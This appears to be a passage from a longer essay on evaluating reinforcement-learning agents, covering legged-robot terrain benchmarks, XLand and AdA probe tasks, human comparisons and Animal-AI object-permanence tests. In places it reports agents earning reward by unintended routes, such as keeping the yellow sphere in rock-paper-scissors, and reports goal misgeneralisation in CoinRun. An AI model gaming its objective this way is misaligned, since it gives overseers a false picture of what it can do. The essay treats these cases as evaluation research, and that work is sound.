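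Much of the benefit came from training on easier levels, even when they were chosen at random. On the Go1, agents trained on random levels from the full range solved 34.9% of the quarter-difficulty levels, while agents trained on random easy levels solved 61.6%. Agents trained with the terrain curriculum scored almost the same on those levels, 62.3%, but they were better prepared for unfamiliar terrain, scoring 45.8% on the held-out suite compared with 38.6% for agents trained on easy levels.

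On three of the five robots, the best method on random levels was not the best on held-out terrain:

| Robot | Best on random levels (*d* = 0.25) | Best on held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | ACCEL-grow, 59.0% |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | Terrain curriculum, 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum, 34.1% | ACCEL, 33.4% |
| Barkour vB | Terrain curriculum, 60.1% | SFL, 45.2% |
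| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC, 17.9% | PAIRED+BiBC, 23.2% |

In the most striking case, SFL on Barkour solved only 31.1% of the random levels, about half as many as the leader, but still came first on the held-out suite. No summary of the random levels alone, whether an average, a percentile or a CVaR, would have ranked it first.

The CVaR results are more reassuring. On every robot except Spot, the top group on the worst quarter of the quarter-difficulty levels contains only methods that are also in the top group on average, so these methods did not achieve their high averages by doing worse on the hardest levels. For ACCEL-LP on the Go1, the cross-fitted success rate was 63.7% on the worst quarter and 64.0% on average. On the W01-TEK, one method scored 90.3% on its worst quarter and 89.9% overall, a difference that can only be noise. Apparently the levels at this difficulty differed so little for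 that robot that its failures depended mainly on chance.

Some failures were also unavoidable, because the robots receive random commands that include turns. Even a Go1 that followed its commands perfectly would end up far enough away to succeed in only about 70% of episodes, so ACCEL-LP's 64.0% is much closer to the maximum than it looks. XLand's normalised scores were meant to solve this problem.

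### How the aggregate changes the winner

To combine results from the five robots, Gilewicz and colleagues rescale the success rates on each robot so that the worst method's average becomes 0 and the best method's becomes 1. They then take the interquartile mean of each method's 25 results, one per robot and run. The table gives the rescaled averages for three methods on the quarter-difficulty levels. The interquartile means are published, and the other figures are calculated from the published success rates.

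| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot | Plain mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL-LP | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Terrain curriculum | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| ACCEL | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

ACCEL-LP ranks first of the three methods by interquartile mean but last by plain mean. Its five runs on the Spot robot were poor. The interquartile mean drops the worst quarter of its 25 results, about six, so it probably excludes nearly all of the Spot runs. The uncertainty intervals of the three interquartile means overlap, so that ranking isn't firm anyway. But a reader who saw only the last column couldn't tell that ACCEL-LP had trouble with one of the five robots.

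The plain mean has a different flaw, which is that the rescaling treats each robot's range of scores as equal. All fourteen methods lie within 3.8 percentage points of each other on Spot but span 39.4 on the Go1. The rescaled score also depends on which methods are included. One version of PAIRED solved 0.2% of the levels on the Go2 and so sets the zero point there, which gives full-range random training a rescaled score of 0.58 on that robot. If that version were left out, the reference would move, as it did on XLand's validation set, and the same policies would score 0.41.

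A method can also be in the top group because its runs vary so much that it is hard to distinguish from the best. On the W01-TEK, the top group includes a version of PAIRED that averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points, but excludes training on easy random levels, which averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The tests also don't correct for the large number of comparisons. On the Go1 and Barkour, the agents were still improving when training stopped.

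Like XLand, the benchmark has levels that may be impossible, but it excludes levels by a rule instead of by inspection. A level counts as solvable if any of the 70 policies trained for that robot succeeds on it at least once in one pass, and the scores come from the other pass. On the Go2, this raises ACCEL's success rate at full difficulty from 4.4% to 8.6%, which implies that about half of the levels count as solvable. The rule needs no judgement after the fact, but it also excludes levels that are possible but too hard for all 70 policies.

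Two of the benchmark's other measures recover some of the information lost when scores are sorted. One compares two methods level by level, counting the levels on which each does better and checking whether the typical difference is larger than chance would produce. This check is needed because each success rate comes from 40 episodes, so two identical policies that succeed half the time would still differ by about 0.09 on an average level. In the ten-task example, agents A and B differ by 0.52 per task, so this comparison would easily distinguish them if each score were a success rate over 40 episodes. However, the 40 episodes are pooled from all five training runs, so a success rate of 0.8 on a level could mean that every policy usually succeeds, or that four always do and the fifth never does.

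The other measure increases the size of one terrain feature at a time, on otherwise flat ground, and records the largest size at which the robot still succeeds half the time. On the benchmark's common scale, the terrain curriculum got the Go1 up stairs 4.1 cm high, and no method got it across gaps wider than 2.7 cm. The Go2 and Spot failed at gaps of every size tested. Unlike a percentile, results like these show which obstacle stops the robot, but they don't show what happens when a gap comes at the top of a staircase.

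## What do hand-built probe tasks add to generated ones?

Researchers build probe tasks by hand to test specific situations, such as how a robot dog copes with a gap at the top of a staircase. A generator that places obstacles at random may never produce that staircase, and if it did, the result would be hard to find among thousands of others. DeepMind made 42 probe tasks for XLand and another 58 for XLand 2.0, and kept all of them out of training.

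### XLand's 42 probes

Stooke and colleagues wrote tasks by hand partly because generated ones are hard to interpret. If an agent does well on a goal with three options of three predicates each, in a random landscape, with a co-player that is busy with something else, it is hard to tell which skills it needed. Most people know which skills a hand-written task like hide and seek requires. Many of the probes also involve situations that the training generator produces extremely rarely or not at all.

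Several probes are familiar games, such as hide and seek and king of the hill. In capture the flag, the agent earns a reward while its own cube and its opponent's are both on the floor of its base. In "Stop Rolling", the agent has to keep a sphere from rolling down a slope without holding it. In "Make Follow", the co-player follows the agent, and the agent has to lead it onto a floor of a certain colour. Some names don't describe the task, such as "Solve AGI", in which the agent has to put a black sphere on a certain floor while another player tries to stop it.

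The final agent's average return on the 42 tasks was 585 out of a maximum of 900, so it earned at least 65% of what the best possible policy would. The true percentage is probably higher, because even a perfect player needs time to reach things and opponents get in the way. But 585 is a plain average of returns, a measure the same researchers rejected for the generated test set, and easy tasks count heavily in it. In "Stay Where You Spawn", an agent that does nothing can earn 900, which adds 21 points to the average.

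The paper also lists whether the agent ever earned a reward on each task. It did on 36 of the 42, or 86%, compared with 95% of the generated test tasks. These are the six failures:

| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it can see but can't walk straight to |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a following player to a certain floor |
| Make Follow Hard | The same, with a higher and smaller floor |
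| Sheep Herder | Get the other player to stand near certain objects |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object on the other side of a wide gap |

The agent scored zero on six tasks in the list, so its average return on the other 36 must be about 683. The list is more informative than either average because it shows that three of the six failed tasks require the agent to move another player and two require it to build something. To find such a pattern behind a percentile score on generated tasks, one would have to break the score down by task.

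The tool-use entries in the list don't quite match the rest of the paper. According to the list, the agent failed the climbing task but earned a reward on a version of the gap task with a narrower gap. Yet the text describes a successful climb, in which the agent throws objects around until a slab lands against a ledge, freezes the slab in place and walks up it. It also describes agents falling into the chasm and getting stuck there. The successful climb may come from a different scene, since the text mentions other climbs that need several ramps, which the agent never managed. Or someone may have swapped two entries in the list, which would still leave six failures. The climb is a single recorded episode, so it doesn't establish how often the agent would succeed.

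An agent can also earn rewards, and so pass a probe, without finding the solution that the game's rules suggest. In one version of XLand's rock-paper-scissors, the co-player always tries to hold the yellow sphere. Purple beats yellow, but the final agent never tried to pick up the purple sphere. It earned rewards by taking the yellow sphere away and keeping it.

### What single failures taught

In the gap tasks, a chasm lies between the agent and the object it has to reach, and a player that falls in can't get out. The agent needs to build a ramp across, but it falls in instead. Stooke and colleagues point out that the training worlds had no places a player couldn't escape from. An agent that fell during training could lose some time but never the rest of the episode, so it had little reason to learn to avoid falling.

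More generated tests could not have exposed this, because the generator never makes such a chasm. The researchers found it by asking what all the training worlds had in common and building a world without it. Their explanation is plausible, but the probe doesn't rule out others. The agent had to cross the chasm to earn any reward, so it may have fallen in because it couldn't build a ramp, not because it failed to avoid drops. A cleaner probe would put a chasm on the direct route to the object and leave a safe detour, so that an agent that still fell in would clearly be ignoring the danger.

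In the task where the co-player follows the agent, the agent can't see the co-player's goal, so it could discover that it was being followed only by moving around and watching what happened. It never did this, and it earned no reward. After 100 million steps of extra training on the easy version, which took about half an hour, it earned rewards consistently. The controls and the network were therefore good enough for the task, and the agent had lacked only the behaviour. However, practising with one follower in one world may have taught it a route to the right floor, which wouldn't help with a different follower somewhere else.

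Stooke and colleagues gave the agent the same extra training on several other probes, which raised its score on these tasks from 39% to 77% of the maximum of 900. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps scored 9%. The initial 39% was lower than the agent's 65% on the full list because the researchers had chosen harder probes for this experiment. The agent and the scoring method were the same in both cases.

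### One change, many tasks

A probe can be a single scene, but a researcher can also design one unusual change by hand and apply it to many generated tasks. Stooke and colleagues did this to test whether the agent could cope with a new goal in the middle of an episode, which never happened in training. They drew 500 tasks with single-predicate goals from the test set and used a co-player that never moves. The agent played for 450 steps with one goal, then for 900 steps with another, and only the second part counted.

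For comparison, they ran the same agent on the same games but wiped its memory when the goal changed, so that it started the second part as if the episode had just begun. The two scores were almost identical, so leftover memories from the old goal apparently didn't hurt the agent's performance.

The design of the network makes this less surprising. The part that remembers the episode receives images and information about what the player is holding. The goal enters at a later stage, so the agent can't store its old goal directly, though its memory may contain traces of what it did to pursue that goal. A network that mixed the goal into its memory might do worse on the same test. The tasks were also the easiest kind, with nobody interfering. Still, an average over 500 tasks is much better evidence than one successful video, and it supports a prediction about other simple tasks from the same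 generator.

The researchers tested hide and seek in a similar way. They took 13 saved versions of the final agent from different points in its training and played every version against every other, and against itself, in 1,000 worlds per match-up. Later versions were generally better at both hiding and seeking, though the agent had never trained on the game or against any of these versions. Because the researchers fixed the rules by hand and varied the landscape, the result doesn't depend on a lucky hiding place, but it isn't evidence about games with other rules.

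### AdA and a hundred human players

AdA, the XLand 2.0 agent, remembers its earlier attempts at a task, so its 30 single-player and 28 two-player probes mainly test whether it improves with practice. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes all of them. In "Push, Don't Lift", hidden rules destroy any object the player picks up, although nearly all training tasks involve picking things up. In "Don't Peek", the player earns rewards from the start but destroys any object it looks at, so it should look at the sky. Four tasks called "Same Signature" look alike, with the same world, goal and number of hidden rules, but the rules differ, and the player can only find out which version it is in by experimenting.

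Another advantage of some probes over generated tasks is that their designers know the best possible result. In "3 Spheres Jumbled", holding the right one of three spheres produces the object the player needs, and there is time to reach only one sphere per attempt. A player with a perfect memory has a 1/3 chance of choosing correctly on the first attempt. On the second it has a 2/3 chance, because it either repeats a correct choice or picks from the two that remain, and on the third it is certain to choose correctly.

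For the single-player probes, DeepMind recruited 100 human players. Each first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and game mechanics. Players would remember a task they had already done, so each did each probe only once, as a series of one, two, three, five or eight attempts. Each player did the probes in a different order. Technical problems invalidated 3.4% of the 3,000 series, leaving about 19 for each combination of task and number of attempts. AdA played each combination 50 times.

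The median score over the 30 tasks rose with the number of attempts for both AdA and the human players. AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few attempts, which is the basis for the claim that it adapts on a human timescale.

The players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the paper includes a second comparison that divides each side's scores by that side's own maximum. Suppose people score 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 after one, two and three attempts, and AdA scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After the division, both score 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This removes the effect of lag if lag lowers people's scores by the same proportion every time, but it would also remove a real difference in skill. The second comparison can therefore show how fast each side approaches its own best score, but not which side is better.

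AdA and the human players also had very different experience before the test. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at its normal speed. The human players had done 23 practice tasks, though they also knew a good deal about objects from ordinary life. The experiment compares how quickly each learns a new task after that preparation.

Results on individual tasks are more revealing than the medians. Only people could solve "Spacer Tool", where lifting or touching either of two objects destroys it, so the player has to use a third object to push them together. Only AdA could solve "Small Workstation" with all the rules visible. The player has to combine eight objects on top of a plateau, and bumping into one too hard can knock it over the edge. The paper attributes the human failures to the difficulty of the controls, and lag would have made precise movement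 even harder.

DeepMind investigated some of AdA's failures by having an expert human player control the first attempt while AdA received the usual images, then letting AdA continue alone. On "Spacer Tool", neither this demonstration nor extra training on the probes helped, so AdA evidently lacked more than the idea of using a tool. In a bare list of results, this failure would look the same as the first XLand agent's failure to lead a follower, which half an hour of training fixed.

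A demonstration did help with a pair of probes called "Object Permanence". The player starts in view of a black cube and a yellow one, then loses sight of both and has to choose between going left to the black cube and right to the yellow one. With few attempts, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube, because it tended to go to the black one. After watching a person go to the yellow cube, it went there on the next attempt.

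The pair of tasks exposed a bias from training, but colour and direction change together in them, so, as the researchers acknowledge, AdA may have preferred either black cubes or turning left. Two more tasks with the cubes swapped would separate the explanations, much as Langosco and colleagues' passable wall showed that their CoinRun agent was moving right. These tasks would have been easy to add, and one strength of hand-built tasks is that researchers can follow a surprising result directly with another test.

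The two-player probes include several kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked* and a task in which the players must pass objects to each other over a wall. The human comparison didn't cover these probes. In the wall task, AdA improved with practice when its partner was another copy of AdA. Two copies of the same network probably behave similarly, so the result is weak evidence about how AdA would perform with an unfamiliar partner.

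### Fixed mazes and racetracks

A more practical reason to use chosen test levels is that results from different training methods should be comparable if everyone tests on the same mazes. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, used a suite of 12 mazes with names like Labyrinth and SixteenRooms. They trained agents on generated mazes of 13 by 13 squares with 25 wall blocks and tested them on the suite without further training. They ran each training method five times, and each resulting agent played every test maze 100 times.

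The table gives the share of episodes solved on six of the mazes and the average over all 12. Robust PLR is a version of prioritised level replay that trains only on replayed levels. Improved PAIRED adds a bonus for less predictable behaviour and a rule that makes the main agent imitate the second agent, whose results PAIRED uses to choose levels.

| Maze | Robust PLR | PAIRED | Improved PAIRED |
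|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 0.27 ± 0.17 | 0.77 ± 0.15 |
| Maze | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.26 ± 0.19 |
| Maze3 | 0.67 ± 0.16 | 0.20 ± 0.20 | 0.58 ± 0.15 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.19 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| SixteenRoomsFewerDoors | 0.48 ± 0.17 | 0.18 ± 0.16 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
| SmallCorridor | 0.78 ± 0.09 | 0.35 ± 0.19 | 0.59 ± 0.21 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 0.59 ± 0.06 |

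The margins in this experiment are almost certainly standard errors, although the paper labels them as standard deviations. It labels the margins in a very similar experiment as standard errors. The difference matters because, with five runs, a standard error is less than half the standard deviation. If only one run out of five ever solves a maze, and it does so in a share *x* of its episodes, the average is *x*/5 and the standard deviation is *x*/√5. Dividing that standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of *x*/5, which equals the average. Three entries in the full results have a margin equal to their average, including PAIRED's 0.20 ± 0.20 on Maze3.

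If so, PAIRED's result of 0.20 on Maze3 probably came from one agent that always solved the maze and four that never did. The 0.20 would then be the average solve rate across the five agents, not any single agent's chance of finding the exit.

The suite can separate a good method from a bad one. Improved PAIRED beats the original by 0.35 on average, more than three standard errors. But the suite can't separate the two leading methods, which differ by less than two standard errors on every one of the 12 mazes. The results also depend on the training mazes. When Mediratta and colleagues let the number of wall blocks vary from 0 to 60, improved PAIRED scored 0.47 on the same suite, compared with 0.52 for PAIRED with only the bonus and 0.49 for PAIRED with only the imitation. In the original experiment, those two partial versions had scored 0.45 and 0.18, well behind the combination.

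The researchers also tested agents on 20 racetracks copied from real Formula 1 circuits, which is a good way to get test levels they didn't invent. A version of PAIRED in which the two agents imitate each other did best, averaging 641 points to Robust PLR's 531 and scoring highest on 19 of the 20 tracks. The same version solved only 39% of the mazes with 25 blocks, so the winner on either suite couldn't have been predicted from results on the other.

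Solve rates may not be comparable even when the mazes are identical. Mediratta and colleagues ran their test episodes one after another, and warn that an earlier paper ran several at once, which favours short episodes. As an extreme example, suppose an agent solves a maze half the time, in 50 steps, and otherwise wanders until the 250-step limit. An evaluator starts 100 copies of the maze together, restarts each one when it ends, and stops after 100 finished episodes. About 50 copies succeed at step 50, then 25 of the restarted ones at step 100, and so on. By step 200 about 94 episodes have ended, all of them successes, while the failures are still running. The agent's apparent solve rate would be about 94%, although its real rate is 50%.

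A larger suite reduces the influence of any single maze. For *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) built 150 problems by hand, each pairing a small grid world with an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". The problems test abilities such as long-term planning, exploration and working out unstated steps. Hand-building is especially useful here because most random pairs are impossible to solve, such as an instruction to open a red door in a world without doors.

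Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested the agents on a large random sample of problems, and the results differed from those on the hand-built problems in one respect. Agents trained with ACCEL and with Robust PLR ended up about equally good on the hand-built problems, though ACCEL got there sooner, but ACCEL was clearly better on the worst-performing problems in the random sample. This difference may be partly due to the choice of summary statistic. The researchers used CVaR, which averages only the worst results, for the random sample and the interquartile mean for the hand-built problems. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, which could easily include a probe that one method always fails and another sometimes solves.

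### Who chooses the probes?

The XLand agent's score of 36 successes out of 42 depends heavily on which probes the designers included. They could reasonably have added ten more tasks about leading a follower, and if the agent had failed them all, its participation would have dropped from 86% to 69%. They could also reasonably have added ten more versions of hide and seek, which would probably have raised it to 88%.

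The number of tasks also overstates the range of abilities they test, because some tasks are versions of the same puzzle. Judging by their names and descriptions, AdA's 30 single-player probes fall into about 19 groups. Variants within a group are still useful. For example, comparing a task with hidden rules to the same task with visible rules helps separate trouble finding the rules from trouble carrying them out.

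An agent's developers usually design its hand-built probe tasks. The AdA paper credits six people with writing tasks, all of whom also helped to build, train or analyse the agent. Developers know the generator best, so they also know what it can't produce, but they are unlikely to build a probe for a weakness that hasn't occurred to them. They may also prefer tasks that make an interesting video over ones in which the agent stands still.

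Using the probes to make decisions creates a subtler problem. DeepMind never trained the main version of AdA on its probes, but it used the probe scores to choose the training settings for its best agent, and then compared that agent with people on the same single-player probes. Choosing the highest of several scores tends to favor lucky results as well as good settings. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and chance moves each agent's score by a standard deviation of 0.04, the largest that DeepMind measured between training runs for the median score on its generated tasks. The best of the ten would then score about 0.06 too high on average. The effect could be larger on the probes because there are only 30 of them. It probably isn't large enough to explain AdA's improvement over repeated attempts, but the human players had no such advantage.

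Mediratta and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. They used Labyrinth, Maze and SixteenRooms to tune their methods, then included all three among the 12 test mazes. Leaving them out makes little difference, since Robust PLR still averages 0.63 and improved PAIRED 0.58. However, four of the remaining nine mazes (Labyrinth2, Maze2, Maze3 and SixteenRoomsFewerDoors) sound like close variants of the tuning mazes. Leaving those out too changes the averages to 0.67 and 0.57. This doubles the gap, though with five mazes left it could still be due to chance.

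Probes can also stop being unusual because the generator changes. In training, the first XLand agent never faced mistakes it couldn't undo, but AdA faced them throughout because XLand 2.0 has dead-end rules. For AdA, a probe like "Irreversible Production", in which a wrong step ruins the task, therefore tests a kind of problem it had often practised. A probe suite needs checking against each new generator, even if the probes haven't changed.

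One remedy is to keep two sets of test levels, one to guide training and one to measure the final agents. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) use a teaching program that chooses the next training level based on the agent's results on a fixed first set. They measure the final agents on a separate set, which is the same for every method. The agents train on neither set. Their levels are randomly generated, but the division would work equally well for probes. More probes would have to be built by hand, and the second set would stay independent only until someone used its results to improve the next agent.

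## Can a catalogue of observed behaviours predict the next situation?

A pass or fail on a probe task doesn't record how the agent behaved, so DeepMind's researchers also watched the final XLand agent play and described its habits. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the blog post that announced the results, lists trial-and-error experimentation, "glimpses of tool use" and growing cooperation. Such a list helps with prediction only if the agent keeps behaving in these ways when the situation changes.

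### Three recorded episodes

Stooke and colleagues present three case studies, each based on a single episode. They plot the network's value estimates (its running predictions of future reward) beside pictures of the episode. When a goal has several options, the network makes one estimate for the whole goal and one for each option, and these estimates influence its actions.

In one episode, the agent switches between options. It can earn rewards in several ways, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first it sees the pyramid and the floor but no sphere, and the estimate for the whole goal is closest to the one for the floor option. About 2.5 seconds in, the sphere comes into view, the estimate for the sphere option jumps, and the agent takes the pyramid to the sphere. Stooke and colleagues see a hint of "intentional decisions" here, and the estimates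 make that account more credible than a video alone would. But an agent that simply heads for the nearest useful thing might behave the same way, and only repeated trials with the sphere and the floor at different distances could distinguish the two explanations.

Another episode comes from the cube puzzle mentioned earlier, in which the purple cube has to be near both the black and the yellow one while those two stay apart. The agent brings all three together, looks at them after about 10 seconds, and then keeps rearranging them. After about 50 seconds it stumbles on an arrangement that works, looks at it, and stops. It receives no reward signal while playing, so it has to judge from the images whether it has succeeded. Stopping suggests that it recognised success, but its value estimate stays low even then, which suggests that it didn't.

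There is better evidence that the network's internal activity generally reflects success. Stooke and colleagues recorded this activity at 180,000 moments in test episodes and sorted the patterns into 900 clusters. A moment's cluster alone predicted whether it was rewarded with at least 80% accuracy, giving rewarded and unrewarded moments equal weight. This result covers thousands of episodes, whereas the claim that the agent experiments until it succeeds is based on the cube puzzle and a few similar videos.

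In the remaining case study, described in the previous section, the agent uses a thrown slab to climb to a purple pyramid. No ramp leads to the upper floor, which never happens in training, and the agent walks around a red block before it starts throwing objects. Its value estimate rises sharply once the slab is in place and the agent sees the pyramid beyond.

### Looking for a ramp, or stirring things up?

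Stooke and colleagues offer two explanations for the throwing. The agent might be "looking for a ramp hidden underneath", or it might have a habit of moving things around when it doesn't know what to do, "trying to increase the entropy of the environment". The agent's value estimate rises only after the slab has landed, which shows that the agent can recognise a way up when it sees one. Both explanations allow for this, so the value estimate can't be used to choose between them.

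The explanations do lead to different predictions in other scenes:

| Changed scene | If the agent is looking for a hidden ramp | If the agent stirs things up when stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Every loose object is too small to hide a ramp | It leaves the objects alone | It throws them anyway |
| It has already looked under every object | It stops lifting them | It keeps throwing them |
| It is stuck on a task where no ramp would help | It leaves the objects alone | It throws them anyway |

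XLand's tools could produce all of these scenes, though none are from the paper. A third possibility is that the agent is trying to build a ramp, in which case it should throw slabs more often than spheres, and towards the ledge more often than away.

The throwing also needs a baseline. If the agent throws objects just as often when a ramp is in plain view, being stuck doesn't explain the throwing. Each comparison should cover many worlds, and the researchers should decide what counts as a throw before they look at the results.

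Videos in DeepMind's blog post show the same agents reaching the pyramid in several different ways, so the success with the slab wasn't a one-off. DeepMind cautions that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although it says they occur consistently. But the case studies don't give a success rate, and the same videos could come from an agent that succeeds nine times in ten or once in a hundred.

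### Thirteen versions of one agent

The catalogue's claims about other players have more data behind them. The 13 checkpoints of the final agent that played hide and seek against each other, saved 10 billion training steps apart, also played two other games. Each game had 13 × 13 = 169 pairings, with 1,000 episodes per pairing. If a behaviour occurs in half of a pairing's episodes, the standard error of its measured frequency is only about 1.6 percentage points.

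In hide and seek, progress alternated several times between hiders and seekers. For a while, the newest hiders kept improving on older ones while the earliest seeker remained the best choice against them. Then the seekers improved while the hiders did not. Stooke and colleagues think the skills came from other games, some of which required the agent to see a co-player that was pursuing its own goal.

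A second game tests whether agents avoid conflict. One player has to put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, and the other has to put the yellow sphere on a grey floor. The spheres are equally far away, so the first player loses nothing by taking the purple one and avoiding a fight. Later checkpoints did this more often, even though it didn't necessarily increase their reward.

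However, an agent with a growing preference for purple would produce the same trend, and so would one with a growing preference for one side of the room, because the appendix specifies a single world for this game (the main text describes 1,000 worlds per pairing). More episodes in that world can't separate these explanations from conflict avoidance. Swapping the two spheres would test for a preference for one side. Giving the other player the purple sphere as its target would test for a preference for purple. Replacing the other player with one that never moves would show whether the choice depends on the other player's actions.

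The last game is based on Chicken, a standard problem in game theory in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 1 |
| **Dominate** | 2 | 0 |

The numbers are the first player's payoffs. Later checkpoints cooperated more with copies of themselves and were more likely to dominate very early checkpoints. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner.

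The labels "cooperate" and "dominate" are stronger than the game justifies. A player in XLand never receives more than 1 reward per step, so the 2 in the table means that a dominating player has two ways to get a reward, not that it gets twice as much. An agent therefore gives up no reward per step by cooperating. The cooperative option also requires the other player to see a yellow pyramid, while the dominating options require the other player not to see it. A poorly trained co-player that looks away from the pyramid therefore rules out cooperation and makes domination easier, whatever the better agent is trying to do.

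The tournaments show that the policy's behaviour in these three games changed during training, and they support a reasonable guess about how a checkpoint saved between two of the 13 would play. They provide little evidence about whether training in XLand makes agents more peaceful in general, because all 13 checkpoints come from one training run, and another run might have produced the opposite trends. The co-players come from the same run, so the trends may not hold with a person or an agent from another laboratory.

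### Morgan's canon

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the problem raised by the thrown slab, that an action can suggest more understanding than the animal has. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Morgan's terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches, but Morgan had watched it learn the trick by accident, through repeated attempts.

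Under Morgan's canon, researchers should not credit the XLand agent with searching for a ramp if a habit of throwing things is enough to explain the video. This doesn't establish that the habit is the true explanation. Morgan later added that the higher explanation remains open if there is independent evidence for it. It is also unclear what "lower" means for a neural network, since a simple rule may be no easier for it to learn than a complicated one. The canon is most useful for designing experiments. A researcher can identify the simplest policy that could produce the behaviour, then build a task on which that policy fails.

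Animal-AI, a simulated arena with realistic physics, applies this approach to artificial agents. Green and yellow balls stand for food, and red zones end the episode. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues introduced it in *The Animal-AI Environment: Training and Testing Animal-Like Artificial Cognition* (2019). They contrast ethologists, who watch animals in their natural surroundings, with comparative psychologists, who design controlled experiments. XLand's case studies are closer to ethology.

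The Animal-AI test battery has 300 tasks with three variants each, 900 in total. They range from fetching food in an open arena to choosing the right tool to pull food out of a danger zone. The organisers of a 2019 competition kept all of them hidden from the entrants. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later tested more agents on the battery in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023). Dreamer-v3, a leading reinforcement-learning method at the time, would have come 25th out of 64, even though it had been trained on one variant of every task. A short hand-written program that approaches food and avoids danger would have come 27th. A middling score on this battery is therefore not evidence that an agent has anything more sophisticated than a few fixed rules.

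### A reward in a hole

*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows the value of a control task most clearly. It tests object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In one test, the player stands on top of a ramp, watches a reward drop into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor, and then has to go to the right hole and drop in. The holes are deep enough to hide the reward in the test version, but shallow enough to leave it visible in the control version. Everything else about the task is the same, including the ramp, the steering and the choice among holes.

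The researchers compared trained agents with 30 children aged 4 to 7, with agents acting at random, and with a rule-following program. The program approaches any reward it can see and steers around obstacles, but it has no memory. It therefore shows how far an agent can get without object permanence. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each player got the reward:

| Player | Reward visible | Reward hidden |
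|---|---|---|
| Children | 70.83 | 69.18 |
| Dreamer-v3, trained on basic tasks | 44.17 | 3.65 |
| Dreamer-v3, also trained on the control tasks | 70.42 | 5.73 |
| Rule-following program | 58.00 | 3.85 |
| Random agents | 8.72 | 3.27 |

With the reward visible, the better Dreamer agent did as well as the children. A video of it walking down the ramp and dropping into the correct hole would have looked like an agent keeping track of a reward. With the reward hidden, it did barely better than chance. The control result shows that it could handle the ramp and the steering. Its practice on the control tasks might have taught it to rely on seeing the reward, but the Dreamer agent without that practice had the same drop in performance.

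A second test, adapted from an experiment with chicks, shows why comparing an agent with random play isn't enough. A reward rolls to one side of the arena and disappears behind a wall. The better Dreamer agent found it in 21.43% of attempts, about seven times the random rate of 3.08%. That doesn't show that the agent remembered where the reward went, because the memoryless program found it in 48.57% of attempts. Moving around the arena and approaching whatever comes into view evidently works fairly often. The children succeeded in 68.18% of attempts.

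The two tests also complement each other. An agent that goes where it last saw the reward could pass the test with the holes without understanding anything about hidden objects. Some versions of the chick test defeat this policy by turning the lights off while the reward is still rolling. An agent that always looks behind the largest wall could pass many versions of the chick test, but the test with the holes has no such walls. Success on both tests would be much harder to explain by a simple trick.

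The sample of trained agents is small, with one training run for each set of training tasks, and the agents date from around 2023, so the results don't show what current systems can do. The design would work just as well for current systems, and it would have helped with XLand. The first XLand agent passed two probes in which a black cube and a yellow cube go out of view, but it only had to earn a reward once to pass, so an agent that picked a side at random would eventually have passed both.

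### What outsiders made of the agent

Early readers of the XLand paper drew very different conclusions from the same catalogue. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, compared the agent to GPT-1, the small first model in OpenAI's series of language models. He saw the agent as a proof of concept for general goal-directed agents that would improve rapidly with more computing power.

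The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, published two opinions. In its summary, a contributor credited as Zach praises the analysis of the agent's behaviour, especially the section on experimentation, and concludes from the episode with the yellow sphere that the agent has a "robust" ability to evaluate options. One episode can't show that an ability is robust. This mistake is easy to make with a catalogue of behaviours, because a description such as "switches options" sounds like a lasting trait even when it summarises a single event.

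Rohin Shah, who later led the goal misgeneralisation study discussed earlier, was more sceptical. Shah worked at DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. Shah thought the agents had learned general strategies for one class of games in XLand, not how to solve problems in general, and predicted that they would fail on goals that XLand's goal language can't express and in almost any environment outside XLand. Shah based this prediction on the training data rather than the videos, reasoning that, as a first approximation, a policy copes with changes in a feature if and only if that feature varied a lot during training.

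This rule fits several results already described. CoinRun agents ignored a coin that had never moved during training, and the XLand agent fell into a chasm after training in worlds where it could never get trapped. But the rule fails for at least one XLand result, because the agent coped with goals that changed mid-episode. Forecasters who knew only the training data would have expected the agent to struggle, but they could have predicted its success if they had known that the network keeps the goal out of its memory.

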